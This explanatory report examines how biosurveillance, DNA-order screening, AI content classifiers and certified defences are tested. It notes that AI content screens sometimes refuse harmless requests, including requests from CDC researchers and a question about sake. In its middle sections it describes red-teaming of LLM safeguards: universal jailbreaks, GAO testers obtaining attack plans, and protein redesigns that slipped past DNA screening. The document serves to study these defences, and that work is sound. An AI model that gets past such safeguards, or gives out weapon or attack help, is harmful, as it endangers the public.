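DHS officials said that computer simulations filled the gap. GAO found that one set of simulations modelled imaginary detectors in ideal locations. Another set, which DHS used to choose sites for the real collectors, relied on a 2004 measurement taken for a single agent on a somewhat different system. No study had combined the measured sensitivity of BioWatch's detectors with their actual locations to estimate the chance of detecting an attack of a given size.

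DHS had already cancelled a faster, automated replacement in 2014. GAO recommended that DHS also hold off on upgrading the existing system until it had set performance requirements, including limits of detection. DHS generally agreed.

### How much sequencing an early warning needs

BioWatch could find only the agents on its list. SecureBio's wastewater network uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. But early in an outbreak, very few of the fragments come from the new pathogen, so the chance of noticing it depends on how many fragments the laboratory can afford to sequence.

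In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how many sequencing reads early detection would take. Working with the Nucleic Acid Observatory, they combined data from 481 wastewater samples, collected in four earlier studies, with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. From these they inferred *r*, the share of reads that come from a virus in a week when 1% of people catch it.

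If the virus's share of reads rises in proportion to new infections, its reads add up over the weeks of an outbreak as follows:

total virus reads = reads per week × *r* × (share of people infected so far ÷ 1%)

Grimm and colleagues counted a virus as detected once 100 of its reads had appeared. In one Californian study, *r* for the COVID-19 virus was about 2.4 in ten million. To detect a similar virus by the time 1% of people had been infected, a laboratory would need 100 ÷ 0.00000024, or about 420 million reads a week. The published figure is 430 million because *r* is rounded here. The other two studies that could support an estimate gave very different answers:

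| Source of the wastewater data | Reads per week to detect the virus at 1% infected | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph, California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman, Southern California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Spurbeck, Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

These costs are for one site. If infections double every week, detecting the virus at 0.01% instead of 1% gives about six and a half weeks' extra warning.

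The studies differ 600-fold for the same virus, even after adjusting for how many people were infected. Grimm and colleagues suspect that the sewers and the laboratory methods account for much of the difference. A sensitivity measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity in another. At a billion reads a week, about what SecureBio gets from one sample, the formula predicts detection when 0.43% of people have been infected if the site resembles the first study, and 1.7% if it resembles the second. If the site resembles the third, the virus could infect everyone before it was detected.

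Laboratories can cut costs by using molecular probes that target specific viruses before sequencing. With probes for about 40 respiratory viruses, the cost of detection at 0.01% fell from $7.87 million to $287,000 on the Rothman data. But the probes may make the system less sensitive to other viruses. A laboratory that tested its system only on the targeted viruses would see a large improvement, even if the system had become worse at finding new ones.

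The model also assumes that someone will recognise the 100 reads. This is easy with a known virus, but reads from an entirely new one may not match anything in a database.

Other forecasts depend on similar modelling. IFP projects that nasal swabs from travellers at 20 US airports would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, and that wastewater from aircraft at six airports would reveal it before it had infected 0.04%. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks in a military population. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks sooner than wearable sensors or tests of people with symptoms, but by a smaller margin when the disease spread quickly or made most people visibly ill. They found the real performance of sequencing so uncertain that they recommended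 a small deployment to measure it.

### Measles, planted viruses and blind samples

Ordinary outbreaks provide some real-world tests. SecureBio (2026) reports that its wastewater network once detected a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times. These detections show that the method can be very sensitive, but not how often it misses measles. As SecureBio acknowledges, measuring that would require counting the monitored areas that had measles cases when the network found nothing. This is probably possible, since US doctors have to report measles.

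To test its software for spotting engineered viruses, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) had partners at the University of Missouri add laboratory-made viral particles to real wastewater. They divided one sample into four parts, put a different particle into each of three, and left the fourth alone. Sequencing each part produced 668 million to 840 million read pairs. The software flagged all three particles, one of them from only seven read pairs, and flagged nothing in the untouched part.

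This test covered the whole process from sewage to alert, unlike BioWatch's tests. But three successes in three trials cannot rule out a miss rate as high as 63%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. All three particles came from the same parent virus, and NAO knew the concentration of only one, so the test could not establish a limit of detection. The software also flagged only about 2% of the particles' read pairs, because most fragments of an altered genome show no sign of the alteration. The read counts in Grimm and colleagues' model are therefore too low for a system that must detect the engineering as well as the virus.

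A larger blind test was less encouraging. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) describes GUARDIAN, a detector built for a US intelligence research programme. A separate government-appointed team prepared 100 samples of bacteria, fungi, plants and viruses and did not tell the developers which ones it had engineered. GUARDIAN combines several programs and discards any finding that only one of them makes. It caught 37 of the 60 samples with the kind of change it was best at finding, a miss rate of 38%, and raised false alarms on two of the other 40.

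When a flag from any one program was enough for GUARDIAN to flag a sample, it wrongly flagged 72% of the 40 samples that were not engineered. Human experts who reviewed the findings caught slightly more of the engineered samples, 65%, but had a false-alarm rate of 20% and took five days instead of two hours. The best false-alarm rate, 5%, was measured on only 40 samples, so the true rate could be as high as 15%.

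Before that programme began, nobody had a curated collection of engineered and natural samples for such tests. Better test material now exists. The US standards agency, NIST, makes reference samples with known contents. Kralj, Servetas and colleagues used these in *Analytical Assessment of Metagenomic Workflows for Pathogen Detection* (2025) to compare laboratory methods before trying them on patients' samples. For a 2026 competition, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared data that imitated the release or manipulation of a pathogen. Teams had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of it, according to DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026). Nobody had to handle a pathogen or disclose sensitive information. As with the simulated air base of 1999, the value of the results depends on how closely the simulation matches a real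 event.

AI now does part of the analysis in live surveillance too. SecureBio gives suspicious reads to leading AI models, which handle the clear-cut cases and have reduced human review by about 80%. If a model wrongly dismisses a read, the system may miss the pathogen, so tests that plant material in samples need to include this step.

Speed also needs testing. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the time between sample and result from fourteen days to three. If infections double weekly, they quadruple in fourteen days but grow by only about a third in three. The grant will also pay for tests of whether the laboratory systematically misses any class of virus, and for outside consultants to attack the analysis software.

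An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security imagines an AI system that flags an unfamiliar respiratory virus in the wastewater of three large cities. It asks who would decide whether the finding was contamination or the start of a pandemic, and who would have the authority to respond. None of the tests above covered that decision.

### Screening orders for DNA

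Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Most large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has set voluntary screening standards since 2009. Members check that customers are legitimate and compare each order with a database of *sequences of concern*, mostly from regulated pathogens and toxins. Staff look more closely at any order that matches.

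*Beyond sequence similarity* describes the ideal screen as a rule-out test, one that confirms with high confidence that an order is safe. In practice, screening rules out only known sequences of concern and their close variants. Checking an order against a database can't easily detect a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in it.

Broadening the definition of a dangerous sequence produces more flags. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* compared different interpretations of the US guidance. When the screen also flagged worrying sequences from outside the list of regulated agents, as newer guidance recommended, the number of flags rose 4.5-fold, and a company has to pay someone to review each one.

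### Proteins redesigned by AI

AI tools can now change much of a protein's sequence while, in theory, preserving its function. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, October 2025) tested whether screening software would still recognise dangerous proteins after such a redesign. Microsoft researchers led the team, which included people from DNA companies and screening developers.

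For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), researchers used freely available software to design variants of proteins of concern, then ran the variants through the screening tools that DNA companies use. They did all of this on computers. Every tool missed some variants, and Microsoft's summary of the paper says that thousands went undetected. Jake Beal, one of the researchers, told The Tech (2025) that in an early trial his company's tool caught almost none of 10,000 versions of one toxin.

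The developers then updated their tools. Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec that in a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, meaning those that seemed most likely to work like the original protein.

That is a great improvement, but a 3% miss rate is still far from nearly perfect. At that rate, 23 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. An attacker's actual chance may be lower, because any flagged order could expose the customer and a variant that passes may be useless.

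The team predicted the variants' function but did not make them, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A variant that does nothing is like an equivalent mutant in software testing, and a screen that passes it has not missed an attack. The true miss rate could be below 3% if many of the missed variants were harmless, or higher if the predictions wrongly ruled out some that would work. Laboratory tests on dangerous proteins could settle this, but they would create the hazard the screen is meant to prevent.

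The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) omits this caveat. It cites the study as showing that each redesigned protein kept its function, which the study did not show. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* is more careful, noting that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some such proteins.

A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four updated tools a harder test. Two performed well without further changes, exceeding the US screening framework's standards. The first repair had not been enough for the other two, which improved after another upgrade.

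### Blind orders and missing standards

A DNA company's defence includes both software and the people who check customers and review flagged orders. Testing all of it requires placing an order without warning the company. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT ran with the FBI's knowledge. The team ordered DNA related to two dangerous agents, and most of the companies sent it, including members of the consortium.

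The consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. Testers and companies disagreed about what counts as a miss. A company may reasonably treat an order from a real biosecurity laboratory as less risky than the same order from a stranger, so a tester with genuine credentials can't easily show how the company would treat someone without them. For a blind test to be fair, testers and companies would need to agree beforehand on which orders a company should refuse from which customers.

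No widely accepted rule of this kind exists. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward screening guidance or legislation, but Khan and Thorat find that practice still varies between regions and companies. A few companies are known to test their own screening by trying to get past it, though the scale and results of these tests are not public.

The American framework of April 2024 told federal agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records. The National Academies list six requirements in the framework, and none limits the share of dangerous orders that a supplier's screen may miss. A supplier could therefore meet all six with a screen that misses many dangerous orders. Similarly, DHS ran BioWatch for 12 years without deciding how sensitive it had to be.

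Pressure for stricter rules is growing. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and others called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants screening that adapts to new threats, and secure facilities where testers can work with the most sensitive material.

### Keeping the test data secret

Developers could use a list of the dangerous sequences their screen misses to repair it, but an attacker could use the same list to decide what to order. Khan and Thorat cite a study of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin. The researchers published that figure but withheld the cases in which BLAST missed a real sequence of concern. Outsiders can therefore learn about the program's false alarms but not about its misses, which matter more.

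This conflicts with the advice of Carlini and colleagues to release everything so that others can look for mistakes, and with the scientific habit of sharing work openly. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) argues that preprint servers, where scientists post papers before review, have widened access to research but also made knowledge with harmful uses easier to obtain. The damage from a leak is hard to repair. A developer can update its screening software, but some companies may be slow to install the update, and others may not screen at all.

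As a compromise, Wittmann and colleagues wrote a technical report in October 2023, worked with developers on repairs, and published nearly two years later. They gave the sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who is asking for access and why. This lets qualified researchers examine the results without making the data public.

Another option is for an independent body to keep a secret set of test cases, run each company's screen on them and publish only the scores. The blind test of GUARDIAN worked roughly like this. Secrecy has the advantage that developers can't tune their screens to the test cases. Khan and Thorat also suggest harmless stand-ins and simulated environments, but warn that making a test too safe may leave serious weaknesses undetected.

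Keeping test cases secret, however, means fewer people can check the test itself. Lincoln Laboratory's intrusion data had serious flaws that its organisers did not notice, and Mahoney and Chan could expose them only because they had the data. A secret collection of biological test cases could contain equally misleading clues, and only the few people with access could find them.

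## Testing content screening in AI models

Content screens are much easier to test realistically than biosurveillance, because anyone with an account can try to get past them. Companies have invited hundreds of people to do so and recorded their attempts. The results are much richer than those for BioWatch or DNA order screening, though they depend heavily on who the attackers were and what counted as success.

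### How a screen works

A classifier can take as input the user's request, the model's answer, and the internal signals the model produces as it works. It scores this input, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in an intrusion detector.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a screen. Its staff write rules, called a constitution, that list in ordinary language what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training then generates examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. Anthropic rewords these examples and adds attacks based on known jailbreaks. It trains the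 classifiers on all of these, plus a large collection of harmless requests to reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After the model wrote each word or part of a word, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate got too high.

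### Two trials in 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack an early version of this screen. The company set ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To succeed, a participant had to get answers to all ten questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model with no safeguards.

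When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's, no participant in their trial got more than six of the ten they were after. Participants did extract some harmful information, so the trial supports the claim that the screening resists universal jailbreaks, but not that it blocks every harmful answer.

One report seemed at first to have succeeded, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let parts of an answer through for a short while after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable if the aim is to evaluate classifiers. But such an error can still give users forbidden content, and testers who examined only the classifier would not have found it.

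Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attack, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If such people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, then by the rule of three, 4,720 hours without finding one is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 1,570 hours or so, which is about a week's work for 40 people.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the screen online with eight questions and let anyone try to get past it. It reported that participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The closed trial had not ruled out a universal jailbreak, and finding one in 3,700 hours is well within what its results allowed.

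The closed human trial also tested a screen that refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to sell it. A later version raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. But the evidence for this version's strength came from automated tests, not from the impressive human trial. In those tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

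### The successor system

In January 2026 Anthropic described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The new system judges each answer together with the request that led to it, whereas the older one examined the two separately. To save computing, it works in two stages. The first stage uses less computing and checks everything, passing anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage, which decides whether to block it. Because the first stage cannot refuse anything by itself, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it.

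In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals. The model already computes these signals to answer, so the probe takes almost no extra computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The whole system uses less than a fortieth of the computation needed by the first design that judged requests and answers together.

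Anthropic again offered rewards, this time with eight questions. For each question, a language model listed the points that a detailed harmful answer would contain, and a grader checked how many an answer covered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues classed an attack as high-risk if it produced answers that counted for at least six of the eight questions. That is 75%, the share that FAR.AI's leaderboard requires of a universal jailbreak.

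They report these counts for the old design and two intermediate ones:

| Screen | Testers' queries | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

Four of the 13 finds against the old design produced answers to all eight questions, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four. Only one find against the single classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

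The new designs look about twice as good, but the numbers are small. Even if the first two screens had been equally strong and finds had come at random, the second would have had two or fewer of the 15 finds about one time in four. The comparison is also weaker because the screens guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues do not think this mattered much, and because the rewards and questions changed before the third test.

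The final version of the screen went through more than 1,700 hours of attack and had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities found of any version. No attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. By the rule of three, 1,700 hours without such an attack rules out a rate above about one every 570 hours. The 2025 trial gave a stronger bound because it was longer, although the final version is probably the stronger screen.

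Paid volunteers may also be less capable than the attackers who matter most. In the test of the two-stage screen without probes, no participant found a jailbreak that made the model answer every question in full detail. Experts working outside the reward programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same screen, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2026 that its researchers could still produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

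### How good an answer has to be

Requiring an attack to earn half of an unprotected model's score is a compromise. An attack that earned 49% on all eight questions would count as a complete failure, even if its answers contained the hardest parts. An answer that earned 60% would meet the requirement, but it could omit the one step needed to make the rest useful.

Attacks can also make a model less capable, which reduces the harm a successful attack can do. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It normally got 74.2% of them right, but only 49% under one kind of attack and 32.3% under another. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave describes conflicting evidence. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a jailbreak could cut accuracy by as much as 92%, while more recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models.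 Gleave advises developers not to count on attacks making models less capable. A defence that relies on this effect will get weaker as attackers find methods that damage the model less.

### Harmless requests that the screen refuses

Cunningham and colleagues measured false alarms by running the final screen on live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 500 requests per million, while the 2025 screen had added about 3,800 refusals per million.

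Most of those 500 are probably still false alarms. If ten requests in a million were dangerous and the screen caught them all, only 2% of its flags would be correct. False alarms are more tolerable here than in intrusion detection, because no analyst has to investigate each flag. A user who is wrongly refused can usually rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

But an average over all traffic doesn't show whose requests are refused. Suppose biologists send one request in every 1,000, and all the false alarms fall on them. An overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% would then mean that the screen refused half of their requests. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who have more reason than most people to ask about dangerous diseases.

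In a less serious example, Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to another model. Anthropic had evidently chosen to block many harmless biology questions to be surer of catching dangerous ones. A company can do this in biology because few customers need those answers. Gleave doubts that it can work for cyberattacks, because malicious code is similar to ordinary systems code and AI companies earn much of their money from programming.

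### Hours of expert work

AISI, a government body, attacks companies' models by arrangement with them and reports the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find an equally effective one for the second. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

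The ratio compares two different tasks. Against the first model, the expert used a published attack, so the ten minutes exclude the time spent inventing it, whereas the seven hours include inventing a new one. Once that new attack was public, an attacker might also have broken the second model in minutes, unless its developer had fixed the weakness first.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) explains some of AISI's figures and calls time "a pretty rough metric". Attackers improve with practice and build better tools, so a screen that still takes seven hours to break a year later has probably become stronger. Teams also differ in skill, so a company can't compare its own testers' hours with AISI's.

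Davies says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from about half an hour to five hours. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Differences in resistance came mainly from how much work a company had put into its safeguards, and on which subjects.

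A good result in biology shows little about a model's other safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI identified for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the safeguards that users encountered.

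According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office got all four assistants to produce workable attack plans in the spring of 2026, each in under 12 hours. Two of the plans involved explosives and two involved the electrical grid. The testers tried only one scenario on each assistant, so the results can't be used to rank them.

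Developers now automate part of the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models, and planned to continue after their release. Effort on this scale is encouraging, but judging the screening also requires knowing how many jailbreaks the search found and whether finds were becoming rarer. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran new automated attacks and retested the jailbreaks that earlier testing had found. Retesting is a sensible way to check that old repairs still work, but it relies on a static test set.

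### Success rates per attempt

Gray Swan's tracker measures something different from expert hours, namely the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon. Its tests cover 54 models and include both single messages and longer conversations. The company keeps the questions private so that they do not end up in training data. In November 2026 it published results for three new models:

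| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three did slightly worse on biology, the subject that AISI found companies defend best. The two results are compatible because AISI measures how long it takes to find one attack that works on nearly everything, while the tracker counts each attempt that succeeds once.

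If attempts were independent, 100 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical misuse would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

Results from Gray Swan's competitions show that real attempts are far from independent. In one set of results covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 at that success rate would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant made more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each.

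Many of the others may have given up after a few tries. But the pattern is also what you would expect if skilled people reuse what works while the rest repeat what doesn't. The 76% is probably too high for a beginner, whose hundredth attempt may differ little from the first, and too low for an expert who learns from each refusal.

An attacker may also start with a method that has worked elsewhere. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks on AI agents also work on a different model. Banning users who keep trying should lower an attacker's chances, but Gleave considers bans a weak barrier at present because banned users can easily return.

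The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes how the technology company Cisco compared single messages with whole conversations. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single messages and 24.7% of conversations succeeded. Against Gemini 3 Pro, 18.1% and 73.4% did. The models ranked differently under the two methods, so a buyer who looked only at single messages could have picked the wrong one. In the later Cisco tests of biological weapons questions, reported by Constantin, success rates ranged from 8% to 88% across 15 models.

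### An index for buyers

On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five sets of tests. Four are public, and the firm developed the fifth to test whether refusals withstand common kinds of attack. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, each model gets harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusals get more weight, but a model that refused everything would still not get the best score.

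A single combined score is a fair way to choose a product, but it cannot show whether a defence is nearly perfect. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused every harmful request and answered 70% of the harmless ones would score 90%. A model that got 90% on both would have the same score, although it would answer one in ten harmful requests.

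The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, though Artificial Analysis plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks. Companies may also have trained their models on the four public tests. The index realistically reflects how attackers can access models. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developers' own services, with whatever screens those services apply. It tests *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, without any added screen, because an attacker could leave it out.

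### Whether harder to break is good enough

The reported time needed to get past models' safeguards has risen from ten minutes to seven hours and then, by Gleave's estimate in mid-2026, to weeks for a determined expert attacking OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. This is encouraging, even though different people produced the figures with different methods. It is more encouraging because it persuaded Gleave, who had worked on attacks against machine learning for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers had a lasting advantage. He now thinks that for preventing models from giving detailed harmful help over a long conversation, "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

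His reason is that the attacker's task has changed. An attacker needs only one wrong label from an image classifier, and can get it with changes too small to see. To get a weapon recipe from a language model, an attacker needs the model to interpret the request correctly and keep giving useful help for thousands of words, without any monitor flagging the exchange. This argument is strongest for projects that need many correct answers. It is weaker where one short answer would do the damage, or where the same answer is useful to both honest and dishonest users. Gleave remains pessimistic about the second case.

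Davies, looking at much the same trend, expects attackers to keep improving and thinks defenders are still "a long way from cracking it". If the requirement is that no universal jailbreak exists, no leading screen has met it. AISI broke every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Some screens survived later tests, including those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the list in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but the attackers in those tests did not adapt.

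A company could still defend the more modest claim that breaking its screen takes an expert a certain number of hours. Tests that end in a break are good evidence for this because they measure how long the break took, while a test without a break gives only a minimum. AISI argues that making a screen harder to break is useful even if determined attackers eventually succeed, because it delays the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

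How long that delay lasts depends partly on other companies' models. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. An attacker who can get the same answer from an open-weight model has no reason to spend weeks on a better-defended one. Testing the better-defended model's screen would not reveal that the attacker has this alternative.

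## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

Testers try only some of the possible attacks on a screen, however long they spend, but a proof can cover a whole class of attacks at once. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two 64-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A proof needs only two cases. If *a* < *b*, the function returns *a*, which is the smaller. Otherwise it returns *b*, which is no larger than *a*. These cases cover every pair, including any that an attacker might choose.

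A proof can therefore show that no misses exist, which is the strictest standard, but only for the system and class of attacks it describes. Most defences are much harder to describe than this function.

### Certifying a classifier's answer

Most early defences against adversarial examples failed once somebody designed an attack against them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so those changes have little effect on the result.

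The winning answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

*R* is the certified radius, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and *p*B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

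With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by five levels each, without changing the answer.

The proof finds the worst classifier consistent with what is known, which is that the classifier gives the winning answer on 90% of the noisy copies of the original image. Changing the image shifts all the noisy copies, and the classifier that loses votes fastest has a straight boundary at right angles to that shift. With two possible answers, the winner's share of this classifier's votes after a change of size *d* is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ). In the example, that share is 75% when *d* is 0.3 and falls to 50% when *d* is 0.64. Every other classifier that fits the 90% result does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for a neural network that nobody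 understands.

Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network, so defenders estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the rule of three puts *p*A above 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 2. The rule of three is valid here because the defender chooses the noise and the attacker cannot alter its distribution.

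### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee does not cover larger changes, or changes that look small to a person but alter many pixels, such as a slight rotation. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Guarantees are harder to give for text, because a paraphrase can change nearly every word of a request while keeping its meaning.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2019 results were far from perfect:

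| Size of change | Images with a correct label certified against it | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Adding more noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

Reported figures for newer methods are much higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, of 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0. An earlier method reached 69.8% and 29.2%. These radii measure the total size of the changes to all the pixels, without squaring them, so they cannot be compared with those in the table. The method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation. Unless the certificate allows for the error in that approximation, it is closer to an estimate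 than a proof.

Smoothing has also been applied to intrusion detection. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the detector withstood more attacks than its certificates guaranteed in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to a cautious bound based on 200 samples. Another reason may be that the attacks came from a different model and were not adapted to the smoothed detector.

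### Programs that come with proofs

*Formal verification* applies the same idea to software. Engineers write a *specification*, a mathematical statement of what a program should do, and prove that the program meets it on every input. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. This suits AI well because the checker will reject a model's bad proofs, however many it produces. People still have to trust the checker and the specification, and assume that the compiler and hardware behave as the proof requires.

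AI agents can already do some of this work. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), they searched for faster versions of existing programs and proved each one equivalent to the original. They succeeded on standalone functions and in larger applications, sometimes by reordering the computation or removing intermediate steps. Researchers are also setting bigger tasks. *Vero* (2026) examines whether agents can build whole repositories of verified software, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether models can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs.

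A proof that a patched program is equivalent to the original covers every input, whereas DeepDiff compares the two on only a sample. But equivalence is the wrong goal for a security patch, which has to change what the program does on some inputs. An equivalent program would keep any flaw in the original. The proof also does not cover running time, which can leak a secret.

The specification is often the weakest part. If the specification for OpenSC, the smart-card library, required only that the program never read past the end of its table, a proof checker would accept the wrong patch that rejected every file name. The engineers would also have to require that valid names work as before. If one AI model writes both the specification and the program, it may make the same mistake in both, and the proof checker will still accept the program.

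### Designs that remove a class of flaw

Proving a whole program correct takes a lot of work, and ruling out one kind of mistake is often easier. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust rule out the kind of error that Google's automated patches address in C and C++. The compiler rejects some dangerous code, and the running program checks other operations and stops if one would read outside the proper bounds. This assumes that the compiler and any code that programmers have exempted from the rules are correct. Memory safety also doesn't make the program's logic right. In the mruby case, a memory-safe virtual machine would have stopped instead of reading stray memory, but it would still have given a wrong answer when the first value happened to be a list.

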